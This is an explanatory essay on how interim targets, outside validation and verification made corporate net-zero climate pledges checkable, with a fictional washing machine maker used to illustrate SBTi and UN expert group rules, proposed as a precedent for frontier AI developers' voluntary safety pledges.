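# Interim targets in corporate net-zero pledges as a precedent for AI safety pledges

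## What makes a corporate pledge checkable

A corporate net-zero pledge is a company's promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions close to zero by a stated year, usually 2050, and to remove from the atmosphere as much as it still emits. Such pledges multiplied after governments set a limit on global warming in the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,245 of them among 1,987 of the world's largest listed companies, up from 417 in December 2020. Outsiders can check little today about a promise due in 2050, so investors, campaigners and the United Nations pressed companies to add interim targets, which are measurable results due at stated dates before the final goal. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, and the climate record offers a way to judge whether interim targets would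 work for those promises too.

A manufacturer might promise net zero by 2050, and an AI developer might promise to invest in research on the safety of its models. Checking either promise requires knowing what would count as breaking it and when anyone could tell.

The manufacturer breaks its promise if its emissions exceed its removals in 2050, and an auditor could check this in 2051. Until then, almost nothing it does would break the pledge, even if its emissions rose for twenty years. The AI developer can hardly break its promise, because the promise has no deadline and the developer would still satisfy the wording if it employed only one researcher or halved its safety budget.

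### An invented manufacturer's accounts

Climate pledges rely on accounting rules that AI safety lacks. These rules often come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a joint project of the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. An invented washing machine maker, Brackwell, can illustrate how they work.

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls. For Brackwell, these are the gas in its paint ovens and the diesel in its vans, which produced 40,000 tonnes in 2019. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys, which added 60,000 tonnes. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions along the value chain, from the suppliers' steelworks to the power customers use to run the machines, and comes to 900,000 tonnes.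 A pledge limited to scopes 1 and 2 would leave out nine tenths of Brackwell's emissions. In *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*, Esty and de Arriba-Sellier give the real example of ExxonMobil, whose 2022 pledge covers only its own operations, although in oil and gas the indirect emissions are the ones that matter.

Brackwell must also decide which operations count as its own. Suppose it runs a pressing plant that emits 10,000 tonnes a year, and owns 40 per cent of it. Under the operational control method, Brackwell reports all 10,000 tonnes as scope 1 emissions, while under the equity share method it reports 4,000. The GHG Protocol allows either method, provided the company applies it consistently. Without that condition, Brackwell could cut its reported emissions by 6,000 tonnes by switching from operational control to equity share, with no change at the plant.

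A percentage cut is measured from a base year. Brackwell's scope 1 and 2 emissions came to 100,000 tonnes in 2019 but only 80,000 in 2020, when its factories closed for several months. A promise to halve them therefore allows 50,000 tonnes if the base year is 2019 and 40,000 if it is 2020. The accounting rules leave the choice to the company. According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), the company must pick a year with verifiable data and give its reasons. The definition in Deloitte's *Appendix B — Glossary of Selected Terms* also permits an average over several years, which would reduce the effect of a closure.

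It also matters whether a target covers total emissions or emissions per tonne of product or per dollar of revenue. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* (Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds. If Brackwell halves its emissions per machine and sells twice as many machines, it meets a target of the second kind, but its total emissions stay the same.

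Brackwell can keep emitting under a net-zero pledge, and the largest gap in the phrase "net zero" is how much. From an informal survey of executives and policymakers, Esty and de Arriba-Sellier concluded that stakeholders in most industries will want a cut of roughly 95 per cent, while 60 to 80 per cent with a rigorous offset programme might be accepted as serious in steel, cement or aviation. Brackwell could meet its pledge with a 95 per cent cut, which leaves 50,000 tonnes to balance, or a 60 per cent cut, which leaves 400,000.

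Companies often plan to cover the remainder with carbon credits. Each credit is a tradable claim to one tonne of emissions avoided or removed elsewhere. If Brackwell pays a landowner not to fell a forest, it removes no carbon dioxide from the air, and it prevents an emission only if the landowner would otherwise have felled the trees. Specialists call this condition additionality. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier report that fewer than 5 per cent of offsets have demonstrably removed carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Straub and colleagues found that almost a third of the companies in their database allow themselves to count credits towards net zero, and that 60 per cent of these set no conditions, such as a maximum share.

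A transition plan sets out the actions, spending and governance by which a company intends to meet its target. Brackwell's might include electric paint ovens by 2028, a contract for wind power, a budget for both and a director in charge. Straub and colleagues found some kind of plan behind 860 of the 1,245 corporate targets. They graded the plans on whether companies explained how far each measure would go, covered every scope in the target, scheduled regular reviews and estimated how many tonnes of emissions the measures would save.

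### The parts of a checkable promise

AI safety has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of emissions. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They may publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they will test their models for (help with making a biological weapon, for instance) and what they will do if they find them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Developers have also made looser promises, such as the promise to invest in safety research. The table compares that promise with the manufacturer's pledge, taking both exactly as worded.

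| Part | Question | "Net zero by 2050" | "Invest in safety research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the result? | The company, but no named officer | The company, but no named officer |
| Metric | What does an observer count? | Tonnes emitted, less tonnes removed | Open: money, staff and computing time all fit |
| Boundary | Which activities fall inside? | Open: scopes, gases and joint ventures | Open: what qualifies as safety research |
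| Baseline | Compared with what? | Unnecessary for zero, essential for any percentage cut on the way | None, so a shrinking budget passes |
| Final date | When does the promise fall due? | 2050 | None |
| Interim dates | What is due sooner? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Validator | Who checks the target itself? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Reporting duty | What must the company publish, and how often? | Nothing | Nothing |
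| Consequence | What follows a failure? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The manufacturer's four-word pledge includes a metric and a final date, while the AI developer's includes neither. Both pledges lack all the items in the lower half of the table, and critics of corporate climate pledges focused their demands on those items.

Climate analysts have their own lists of criteria. The Net Zero Tracker, the research project behind the stocktake by Straub and colleagues, scores companies on eight: formal adoption of the target, a target year no later than 2050, an interim target, a published plan, annual progress reports, defined use of carbon credits, coverage of all greenhouse gases and coverage of all three scopes. In 2025, only 90 of the 1,245 companies (7 per cent) met all eight. *Taking Stock* (Black, Cullen and colleagues, 2021) records that Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, also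 asked for a pledge from the organisation's leader. That comes close to naming an owner. Neither list includes an outside validator or a penalty.

Meeting such criteria makes a promise checkable, but not necessarily ambitious. *Net Zero Stocktake 2022* (Hans, Kuramochi and colleagues, 2022) checked whether a company had an interim target, but did not assess whether the target was adequate or even consistent with the company's own net-zero date. Brackwell could promise a 1 per cent cut by 2030 and still get credit for having an interim target.

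A consequence for breaking the pledge is the hardest part to supply, because a company can revise or abandon a voluntary promise. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier argue that investors, customers, campaigners and the press can enforce a pledge almost as effectively as a regulator, through bad publicity, boycotts, short selling and sometimes lawsuits. That may be true, but these groups can punish only a failure they can see. If a pledge lacks a metric, a boundary and a date, any accusation that the company broke it becomes an argument about what the company meant.

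### Validation and verification

Validation and verification are different checks, but even careful writers use the words interchangeably. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier, for example, use both for an outside audit of reported emissions. Under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Conformity assessment — General principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies* (2019), validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about the past is true.

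Suppose that in 2024 Brackwell submits a target to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2019 and 2030. A validator compares the base year, the scopes and the pace of the cut with a published standard, and approves the target. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which has written standards for corporate climate targets since 2015, does this kind of work. In 2031 Brackwell reports its 2030 emissions, and a verifier checks the figure against fuel bills and meter readings. The verifier can confirm a figure of 90,000 tonnes as accurate even though it is 40,000 tonnes above the target. The 2024 approval would still not have been a mistake, because the validator assessed only the target, not Brackwell's later emissions.

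Approval also doesn't cover the years between the check and the target date. ISO's *Conformity assessment — Guidelines for validation and verification programmes* describes each validation or verification statement as normally a one-off opinion on the information available at the time, with no period of validity and no surveillance afterwards. A company that advertises a validated target has shown that the target met a standard when it was checked. Judging whether the company is on course requires verified data for each later year.

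ISO recognises checks of either kind by the company itself, by a party with an interest in the claim, such as a customer, and by an independent body. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier concede that outside auditors are expensive but call self-checking a mistake, because a company has reasons to undercount its emissions and overcount its offsets.

In 2019, ISO named artificial intelligence as a field where validation and verification might one day apply, and the distinction between them carries over fairly easily. A developer's claim that its planned safeguards will be sufficient for a future model needs validation, while its claim that it ran a particular set of tests before releasing its last model needs verification. ISO treats testing as a separate activity from both, so an outside laboratory that tests a model for dangerous capabilities is not confirming the developer's account of its own conduct.

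### A distant date and no date

Unlike AI safety pledges, net-zero pledges usually have a deadline. Straub and colleagues found that among companies headquartered in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, nearly all of those with a net-zero target had set it for 2050 or earlier. More than 300 businesses signed the Amazon-led Climate Pledge, which sets a 2040 deadline. Critics objected that the deadlines were too far away. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier worried that companies free to pick their own year would pick a remote one and put off the work. Hans and colleagues reported that sceptics suspected leaders of making promises to avoid acting during their own time in charge.

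Companies still tend to favour distant targets. Straub and colleagues tracked the 30 largest food and agriculture companies through the first half of 2025. The companies dropped 10 targets due between 2020 and 2029 and added none, while for 2050 they added 15 and dropped three. The researchers allow that some of the abandoned targets may never have been credible, in which case dropping them was a kind of honesty. Even so, the companies were left with fewer targets due while their current managers were likely to be in their jobs.

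In climate policy, delaying cuts does harm even if the company keeps its promise, because warming depends on the total emissions accumulated in the atmosphere. If Brackwell emits a million tonnes a year from 2020 to 2049 and then falls to net zero overnight, it will have added 30 million tonnes. If it cuts emissions by the same amount each year to reach net zero over the same period, it will have added about 15 million. Both paths meet a pledge of net zero by 2050, and only interim targets distinguish between them.

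Companies were slow to set interim targets. In 2022, Hans and colleagues found that only about half of the companies with net-zero targets had an interim target, and that 456 of 702 corporate pledges fell short of minimum procedural standards. *The net zero wave*, by Green, Hale and Arceo, finds that pledges improved between 2015 and 2023 on interim targets and the inclusion of scope 3 emissions, without matching progress on safeguards for offsetting. In 2025, 7 per cent of companies passed every test, but they faced a longer list of tests than the procedural one used in 2022, so the two results do not show a decline.

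Many AI safety pledges lack even a distant deadline, so developers cannot set interim targets by working back from one. Brackwell can take its 2050 goal, choose 2030 as an interim date and state what share of the cut is due by then. The developer that promised to invest in safety research would first have to say what result it expects and by when. A frontier safety framework is a partial exception, since the developer promises to take a given measure before release if a model shows a given capability. This event can take the place of a date, provided that someone other than the developer can tell when it has happened.

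## 2015 to 2021: near-term climate targets and outside validation

Before 2015, most companies that set a climate target chose the figure themselves. Bjørn and colleagues describe the targets of that period as largely arbitrary. Companies seem to have looked at their competitors' targets, their own past performance or what appeared achievable, and critics often found the targets too weak. The Global Reporting Initiative, which writes guidelines for corporate sustainability reports, had long encouraged companies to compare their pollution with global limits, but few did. Outsiders put little pressure on them, and they lacked a practical method for turning a global limit into a figure for one firm.

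Both conditions changed in 2015. In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Their national plans looked too weak to achieve this, so large companies came under pressure to act as well. Around the same time, four organisations set up the SBTi: CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects environmental data from companies through an annual questionnaire; the UN Global Compact, the UN's network for corporate responsibility; the World Resources Institute; and the conservation group WWF. The SBTi both set the methods companies used to calculate their targets and judged the targets they submitted.

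Companies were slow to join at first. SBTi (2020) counted close to 1,000 participating companies in August 2020, but many had only promised to set a target. According to Bjørn and colleagues, 452 companies had approved targets that October and 1,039 had them by November 2021. Another 136 had made that promise between 2015 and 2019 but still had no approved target.

### Why the path matters

Few companies would keep their emissions flat for thirty years and then stop overnight, but a milder delay also adds a lot of carbon dioxide. A firm that, like Brackwell, emits 1 million tonnes a year in 2020 would emit 15 million tonnes in all if it cut emissions in a straight line to zero in 2050. If it instead kept emissions flat until 2040 and then cut them in a straight line to zero in 2050, it would emit 20 million tonnes in the first twenty years and 5 million in the last ten. It would still keep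 its pledge, but its total of 25 million tonnes would be two thirds higher.

Delay also forces steeper cuts later. Suppose the firm's emissions stay flat until 2030, and it then decides to limit its total emissions to 15 million tonnes. It has 5 million left, so a straight-line cut must reach zero in 2040 instead of 2050. If it waits until 2035, it has nothing left. An interim target for 2030 would expose the delay much sooner than a 2050 target alone, because a firm on the straight line from 2020 should be emitting about 667,000 tonnes a year by 2030.

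The same arithmetic applies to the world as a whole. Climate scientists estimate a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. *Pathways to Net-Zero*, the SBTi's technical summary (Chang, Anderson and Aden, 2021), uses the UN climate science panel's estimate of about 500 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C. In its pathways, net emissions use up nearly all of that budget by 2050. Energy and industry emit 450 to 480 billion tonnes and deforestation about 55 billion, while removals take back 20 to 40 billion. The pathways also assume that governments will take "transformative political steps", which no company can promise.

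The budget is uncertain. Two years earlier, SBTi's *Foundations of Science-based Target Setting* (2019) used 670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the same limit, and warned that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how strongly the climate responds. Still, the budget gave the SBTi a quantity that companies had not chosen themselves. AI safety has no agreed equivalent for calculating how fast a developer should improve.

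### Two ways to divide the budget

The SBTi built its methods from a carbon budget, a set of scenarios for how global emissions might fall, and a rule for sharing out the effort, since atmospheric measurements can't determine how much of the remaining budget belongs to one company. It drew on a database of more than 400 peer-reviewed scenarios but narrowed the choice, because a company free to use any scenario could pick the one with the smallest cuts for its own industry.

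Under the simpler sharing rule, absolute contraction, every company cuts its total emissions at the same rate, however clean or dirty it was at the start. The formula is:

**E(t) = E(b) × [1 − r × (t − b)]**

E(b) is emissions in the base year b, E(t) is the most the company may emit in the target year t, and r is the yearly cut as a share of base-year emissions. The SBTi's minimum rate for 1.5°C is 4.2 per cent a year, or 42 per cent over ten years, so a firm that emitted 1 million tonnes in 2020 may emit 580,000 in 2030. From a 2018 base year, the cut by 2030 is 50.4 per cent, which matches the 50 per cent that Chang and colleagues give.

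The 4.2 per cent rate applies to the base year's emissions, not the previous year's. If a firm cut 4.2 per cent of its remaining emissions each year, it would be only 35 per cent down after ten years. The rate is also steeper than a straight line to zero in 2050, which requires 3.3 per cent a year. A firm that kept to the rate would reach zero before 2044, but the SBTi's general pathway slows after 2030 to an average of 2.4 percentage points a year and reaches a 90 per cent cut in 2050.

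The figure of 4.2 per cent rests partly on judgement. Chang and colleagues compared published scenarios and studies of individual industries, and set a range of emissions that they considered compatible with 1.5°C. They took the minimum rate from the top of that range, which requires the smallest cuts from companies. They left out landfill gas and fluorinated gases for lack of data, and treated farming and forestry separately.

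The alternative to contraction is the sectoral decarbonisation approach, which sets targets for emissions per unit of output in industries with a fairly uniform product, such as electricity or steel. All companies in an industry converge on the same figure by 2050. For steel, the SBTi's long-term figure in 2021 was 0.11 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal. A mill emitting 2 tonnes per tonne of steel would need a cut of about 95 per cent, and a cleaner mill emitting half a tonne would need one of 78 per cent. Under contraction, both mills would have to cut their total emissions by the same percentage, and the cleaner mill would get no credit for its earlier investment.

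Like any target per unit of output, convergence does not cap total emissions. For near-term targets, the formula adjusts for a company's starting point and its expected growth, so the target depends partly on the company's own sales forecast.

The SBTi originally referred companies to seven methods for setting targets, and later recommended only contraction and the sectoral approach for scopes 1 and 2. Bjørn and colleagues cite an earlier study of the seven methods, which found that global emissions would substantially exceed the budget if every company chose the method that gave it the easiest target. The SBTi advised companies to compare methods and choose the one that would drive the largest reductions. Companies could ignore this advice, and the SBTi did not require them to disclose which method they had used for their approved targets.

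### From inventory to published target

In 2024 Brackwell, the fictional washing machine maker, submitted a target to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2019 and 2030. The *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (SBTi, October 2021) describes what such an application involves. The steps below apply its rules to Brackwell's submission.

Brackwell starts with an inventory of its emissions. It must count seven greenhouse gases or groups of gases, include its subsidiaries, and use one method to decide which operations are its own. It may leave out no more than 5 per cent of scope 1 and 2 emissions. It must also estimate scope 3, including the electricity its customers use to run the machines. A clothing company, by contrast, can choose whether to count the energy used to wash its shirts, because a shirt does not consume power itself.

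The base year can be no earlier than 2015 and should be a normal year. The SBTi recommended that companies disrupted by the pandemic use a year such as 2019 rather than 2020 or 2021. Brackwell's choice of 2019 is therefore acceptable, although it makes the target easier to meet.

A generous base year could still let a company take credit for cuts it has already made. Suppose Brackwell had already cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 100,000 tonnes in 2019 to 52,000 in 2023. A target of 50,000 for 2030 would look like a 50 per cent cut but require almost no further reduction. To prevent this, the standard also requires the target to be at least as demanding as a straight line from the most recent year's emissions to net zero in 2050. On that line Brackwell would have to reach about 38,500 tonnes by 2030, so its target would fail.

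A near-term target must cover at least 95 per cent of scope 1 and 2 emissions. If scope 3 makes up 40 per cent or more of a company's total, targets must also cover at least 67 per cent of scope 3. Brackwell's scope 3 emissions are 900,000 tonnes, nine tenths of its total, so it needs targets for about 603,000 of those tonnes.

Brackwell then picks a target year between five and ten years after submission, and a method. Contraction requires a cut of 46.2 per cent in scopes 1 and 2 over the eleven years from 2019 to 2030. Brackwell's 50 per cent passes. The rules for scope 3 are looser, because a company has less control over its suppliers and customers. Brackwell can choose among several kinds of target:

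- It can cut the covered emissions by 2.5 per cent of the base-year figure each year, or 27.5 per cent by 2030.
- It can cut emissions per machine by 7 per cent a year, compounded. That gives a 55 per cent cut per machine by 2030, but if sales double, the total falls by only 10 per cent.
- It can promise that suppliers or customers responsible for a stated share of emissions will set science-based targets of their own within five years.

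Under these minimums, Brackwell cuts 50,000 tonnes by halving its scope 1 and 2 emissions and about 166,000 tonnes through the absolute cut in scope 3. If the uncovered emissions stay the same, its total falls by about 22 per cent in eleven years, even though its scope 1 and 2 target qualifies as aligned with 1.5°C.

The formal procedure usually began with a letter committing the company to set a target. New companies joining a campaign for 1.5°C targets had 24 months to bring their targets into line, under the commitment form described by SBTi (2020). The company then submitted its target to the SBTi, which checked it against the published criteria. Firms with fewer than 500 employees could skip most of this. According to Bjørn and colleagues, the SBTi approved these firms' targets automatically when they signed a letter promising to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 30 or 50 per cent between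 2018 and 2030, and to measure and reduce scope 3.

After approval, a company had six months to publish its target on the SBTi's website, or it normally had to go through approval again. Brackwell's entry would commit it to cutting absolute scope 1 and 2 emissions by 50 per cent by 2030 from a 2019 base year. Unlike "net zero by 2050", this target specifies the emissions covered, a baseline and a near-term date, and an outside body has checked it against a published rule.

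The checks were weaker after validation. Companies had to report their emissions and progress every year, but they could do so in an annual report, on their own website or through CDP's disclosure system. None of the standard's 37 criteria required an outside verifier to confirm the figures. Companies had to review their targets at least every five years and recalculate them after a merger, a serious data error or another large change. The SBTi reserved the right to withdraw its validation if a company had supplied incorrect information or later failed to report or recalculate, but it did not list missing the target as a reason.

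### The standard of October 2021

The SBTi began with interim targets alone. As more companies announced net-zero pledges, they used the term in different ways, and in 2019 the SBTi started work on a common definition. The SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* describes two public consultations, a trial by more than 80 companies and an expert group with members from Amazon, IKEA and Unilever as well as Oxfam and the Climate Action Network. The SBTi launched the standard on 28 October 2021. CDP Turkey's *SBTi launched world first net zero corporate standard* lists AstraZeneca, CVS Health and Ørsted, all of which had taken part in the trial, among the first seven companies with approved net-zero targets.

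Companies whose net-zero date was more than ten years away now needed both a near-term and a long-term target. When a near-term target fell due, the company had to calculate another, so it always had a target due within about a decade. The table gives the main rules for most companies.

| Rule | Near-term target | Long-term target |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 5 to 10 years after submission | 2050 at the latest; 2040 for power companies |
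| Coverage of scopes 1 and 2 | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Coverage of scope 3 | At least 67%, if scope 3 is 40% or more of the total | At least 90% |
| Minimum absolute cut, scopes 1 and 2 | 4.2% of base-year emissions a year | 90% overall |
| Minimum absolute cut, scope 3 | 2.5% of base-year emissions a year | 90% overall |
| Carbon credits | Do not count | Do not count |

The minimum cut of 90 per cent narrowed the largest gap in the phrase "net zero", which was how much a company could continue to emit and balance elsewhere. Under its pledge alone, Brackwell could have left 400,000 tonnes to balance with credits. Under the standard, it can leave about 100,000 tonnes. If it uses the permitted exclusions of 10 per cent of scope 3 and 5 per cent of scopes 1 and 2, and those emissions do not fall, it will still emit about 185,000 tonnes. It must balance whatever remains by removing carbon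 dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, in 2050 and every year afterwards.

Paying a landowner not to fell a forest would count towards neither target. The SBTi encouraged but did not require companies to fund such projects as an extra. A company could not say that it had reached net zero until it had met its long-term target, however many credits it had bought. If a company could not make the necessary cuts by its chosen date, the SBTi advised it to look for further reductions first and then to consider a later date.

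The SBTi was tightening its requirements for interim targets at the same time. Until 2019, it had accepted targets in line with 2°C of warming. In July 2021 it announced that it would soon approve new scope 1 and 2 targets only if they were in line with 1.5°C. From July 2022 it cut the maximum target period from 15 years to 10. Selwin Hart, a climate adviser to the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the higher ambition in a statement published by the United Nations (2021), but urged companies to back their targets with clear and credible plans. The standard did not require such a plan for approval, and a UN expert group took up the issue in 2022.

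The standard also left out some of the companies whose emissions mattered most. The SBTi would not validate targets from any company that extracted oil, gas or coal, or that earned at least half its revenue from fossil fuels, because it had not finished its method for them. This kept weak oil company targets off the register, but the best-known system of outside validation therefore did not cover ExxonMobil's pledge.

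### The objection about incumbents

Contraction gives each company a share of future emissions in proportion to what it emits now. In *Corporate emissions targets and the neglect of future innovators*, published in *Science*, Robiou du Pont, Rogelj and colleagues (2024) object that this rewards companies for having polluted. A firm that emitted 1 million tonnes in 2020 would be allowed 580,000 in 2030. A small solar panel maker that emitted 10,000 tonnes would be allowed 5,800, even if the world needs it to build ten factories. If existing companies divide up the whole budget, a firm founded in 2025 gets no share.

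The solar company is also at a disadvantage under the SBTi's accounting rules. Its panels may replace coal power and prevent far more emissions than its factories cause, but a company cannot count avoided emissions towards its target. The rule is reasonable, because a company could otherwise claim almost any amount of avoided emissions by comparing its product with a dirtier one. But it means a company could look worse on its own emissions while helping to cut the world's total.

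Robiou du Pont and colleagues cite the European Union's emissions trading system, which at first gave companies free permits based on their past emissions. Researchers found that this reduced the incentive to innovate and in effect subsidised polluters. Targets per unit of output avoid the problem, because an efficient newcomer can grow, but they do not cap total emissions. Robiou du Pont and colleagues see no formula for individual companies that protects newcomers and also guarantees a limit on total emissions. They also distrust a system in which companies choose among methods offered by a body that depends on their money. In 2023, validation fees supplied 48 per cent of the SBTi's budget, and the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation supplied another 45 per cent.

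The SBTi's sectoral approach answers part of the objection because it accounts for a company's expected growth. But it covers only some industries, and it has the weakness over total emissions that Robiou du Pont and colleagues describe. A broader answer is that the targets are voluntary. The solar company can build its factories without approval from the SBTi or any other authority enforcing the emissions budget, even if older firms' targets already account for all of it.

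That answer becomes less convincing as other people attach consequences to validation. A bank might lend more cheaply to companies with approved targets, or a large customer might refuse to buy from suppliers without them. Bjørn and colleagues note that the Biden administration suggested requiring large federal suppliers to set science-based targets. Under such a rule, a fast-growing firm could lose contracts because of its growth.

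An older dispute concerns whether corporate targets help or hinder regulation. In 2015, when the practice was new, Trexler and Schendler warned that science-based targets could delay climate policy by spreading the idea that companies could do the job instead. They called the link between one company's target and a global goal "voodoo economics". Marland and co-authors replied that corporate initiatives could increase demand for policy and help governments carry it out. In 2022, Bjørn and colleagues still could not say which effect was stronger. Robiou du Pont and colleagues agree with Trexler and Schendler's warning, and want governments to limit emissions across whole markets through measures such as carbon prices and sector-wide goals.

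They do not reject company targets altogether. Robiou du Pont told Dunning, in *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action*, that the targets may have helped to reduce emissions at the largest companies. Their objection is strongest against adding up approved targets and treating the sum as proof that the economy is on course. It is much weaker against using a 2030 target to check on Brackwell, an established manufacturer that has already promised to reach net zero.

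## 2022: the UN expert group's rules for net-zero pledges

By June 2022, 702 companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had a net-zero target. Hans and colleagues applied four tests based on Race to Zero's entry criteria: whether a company had made a pledge (for 2050 at the latest, if it was based in an OECD country), published a plan, set an interim target and reported its progress every year. About a third passed all four. The share had been 26 per cent in December 2020, but the researchers had since dropped the 2050 deadline for companies outside the OECD, so the easier test may explain part of the rise.

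Interim targets were the item most often missing. About two thirds of the companies reported progress every year and close to 60 per cent had published a plan, while half had an interim target for emissions. Some of the other half had a different kind of interim target, such as buying only renewable electricity by 2030, but about a quarter of all the companies had none. Outside validation was rarer still. By June 2022 the SBTi had approved 15 of the 1,133 net-zero targets that companies had submitted under its new standard.

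An early final date did not make a pledge more demanding. Of the 151 companies that aimed for net zero by 2030 or sooner, 57 per cent planned to use offsets, compared with 35 per cent of the 419 that aimed for a year between 2041 and 2050. Of the 28 companies that said they had already reached net zero, at least 23 relied on offsets, and no outside body had validated any of the 28 claims.

NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2022), written with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, tried to calculate how large a cut each pledge required, which Hans and colleagues did not do. It covered 25 multinationals responsible for about 5 per cent of global emissions. Thirteen gave enough detail to work out a figure, and their pledges amounted to an average cut of 40 per cent from 2019 levels across their full value chains. The other 12 had not committed to a specific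 cut by their headline date. Together, the 25 companies had specifically committed to cut less than 20 per cent of their emissions.

Fifteen of the 25 companies had prominent interim targets, but the average commitment for 2030 was a cut of only 23 per cent. The accompanying press release, NewClimate Institute's *Major companies largely fail net zero climate pledge test* (2022), describes two ways such targets can be weak. CVS Health, one of the first companies with a net-zero target approved by the SBTi, might meet its 2030 target with little extra effort because emissions in its base year were extraordinarily high. GlaxoSmithKline might leave important measures until 2028 or 2029. Its 2030 target would then have the same fault as a distant pledge on a smaller scale, with several years of little action followed by a rush.

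The institute rated the integrity of CVS Health's headline pledge "very low", and only Maersk's reached "reasonable". The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. It rated Deutsche Telekom's pledge "low" even though the company was one of three that clearly committed to cuts of more than 90 per cent.

McKenna (2022), who was Canada's environment minister from 2015 to 2019, used the term "climate coasting" for companies that advertise their environmental credentials and carry on much as before. She had not done a count of her own, but she cited findings that only one in three corporate net-zero plans covered the company's full carbon footprint and that none of the biggest corporate polluters had fully explained how it would reach net zero. She blamed the fact that climate initiatives had been voluntary for two decades. In MaRS's *Greenwashing “rewards the bad guys”*, she said that a company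 that did not want to act could simply join a pledge and "coast along".

### The group and its report

On 31 March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Expert Group on the Net Zero Emissions Commitments of Non-State Entities, with McKenna as chair. Non-state entities here are companies, financial institutions, cities and regions. According to IISD, a sustainability research institute, the group's purpose was to address a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility". Under its terms of reference, printed in its report *Integrity Matters* (2022), the group was to provide standards for setting targets, criteria for judging pledges, ways to verify progress and a route from voluntary standards to regulation.

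The group's 17 members included Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank; Mary Nichols, who had chaired California's air pollution regulator; and Bill Hare, a climate scientist. Others came from banking, insurance, campaigning and a Colombian coffee company. Over seven months, the group held more than 40 regional and thematic consultations with over 500 organisations and received 296 written submissions. It also met privately with the SBTi, Race to Zero, trade unions and campaign groups such as Greenpeace. The members endorsed the report overall but did not claim to agree on every recommendation.

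The group launched the report on 8 November 2022 at COP27, that year's UN climate conference, and issued a corrected version on 18 November. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2022) quotes the earlier wording, which called for "net zero by 2050 or sooner". The corrected text calls for net zero carbon dioxide by 2050 and net zero for all greenhouse gases "soon after". For a company with large methane emissions, such as a dairy firm, the change makes the final deadline later and much less definite. The scientific pathways in the group's footnote reach net zero for all gases around 2070 to 2075.

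The expert group sets out five principles before its ten recommendations: ambition, integrity, transparency, credibility, and equity and justice. The principles are too general to test a company against. The recommendations are more specific, and the table lists the rules that make a pledge easier to check.

| Part of the pledge | The group's rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The organisation's leadership makes the pledge in public, for the whole organisation |
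| Boundary | All greenhouse gases and, for companies, scopes 1, 2 and 3 |
| First targets | Within a year of the pledge |
| Interim dates | 2025, 2030 and 2035, with short-term targets covering five years or less |
| Carbon credits | None count towards interim targets |
| Validation | An outside body checks the targets and the method behind them |
| Transition plan | Public, with an update every five years |
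| Reporting | Every year, in a standard and open format |
| Verification | An independent third party checks the reported cuts |

### Applying the rules to one company

If Brackwell had announced its net-zero pledge in January 2023, it would have had until January 2024 to set its first targets under the group's rules, and the earliest would have been due in 2025. The SBTi's October 2021 standard allowed a near-term target to be ten years away, so under that standard Brackwell could have had no deadline until the early 2030s. The group chose 2025 to match the Paris Agreement, which requires governments to strengthen their national plans by that year and at least every five years afterwards.

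The group also appeared to want larger cuts. Under the SBTi's minimum requirements, Brackwell's total emissions would fall by about 22 per cent, or 216,000 tonnes, between 2019 and 2030. The group asked for targets that covered the whole value chain and were consistent with halving global emissions between 2020 and 2030. Halving Brackwell's total would mean cutting about 500,000 tonnes. However, the group also named the SBTi among the bodies that could check a company's targets, and it did not say whether an SBTi-approved target was enough.

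Unlike the SBTi's rules, the group's rules set a consequence for missing an interim target. A company could call itself "net zero aligned" only if its reports, verified by an independent third party from public data, showed that it was meeting its interim targets. If Brackwell emitted 60,000 tonnes in 2030 against a target of 50,000, it would lose the label. It could not buy 10,000 carbon credits to make up the difference, although the group encouraged companies that met their interim targets to buy credits as an extra. But the group could not enforce these rules itself, and depended on alliances, standard setters and governments to adopt them.

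Besides planning for electric paint ovens and a wind power contract, Brackwell would have to publish dated performance indicators in its transition plan. It would also have to show how its capital spending matched its targets, describe how it linked executives' pay to those targets, and name the government policies it was relying on. Each year it would report progress and explain any changes to the plan, so it could still abandon the ovens but would have to explain the decision publicly.

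Each company's annual report would have to be comparable with others'. The group complained that much of the existing information was unpublished, behind paywalls or in formats that outsiders could not compare. It therefore wanted companies to report through public platforms that feed into the UN's Global Climate Action Portal. SBTi monitoring found that even among 1,186 companies with validated science-based targets, only 53 per cent fully reported their progress on all their targets in 2022. For 24 per cent, it found that public information on progress was missing, incomplete or impossible to compare.

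The arrangements for verification were less complete. The group acknowledged that no international system existed for verifying net-zero pledges and that auditors in developing countries would need help to build their capacity. It asked for a study of whether two existing auditing standards were suitable for pledges and progress reports.

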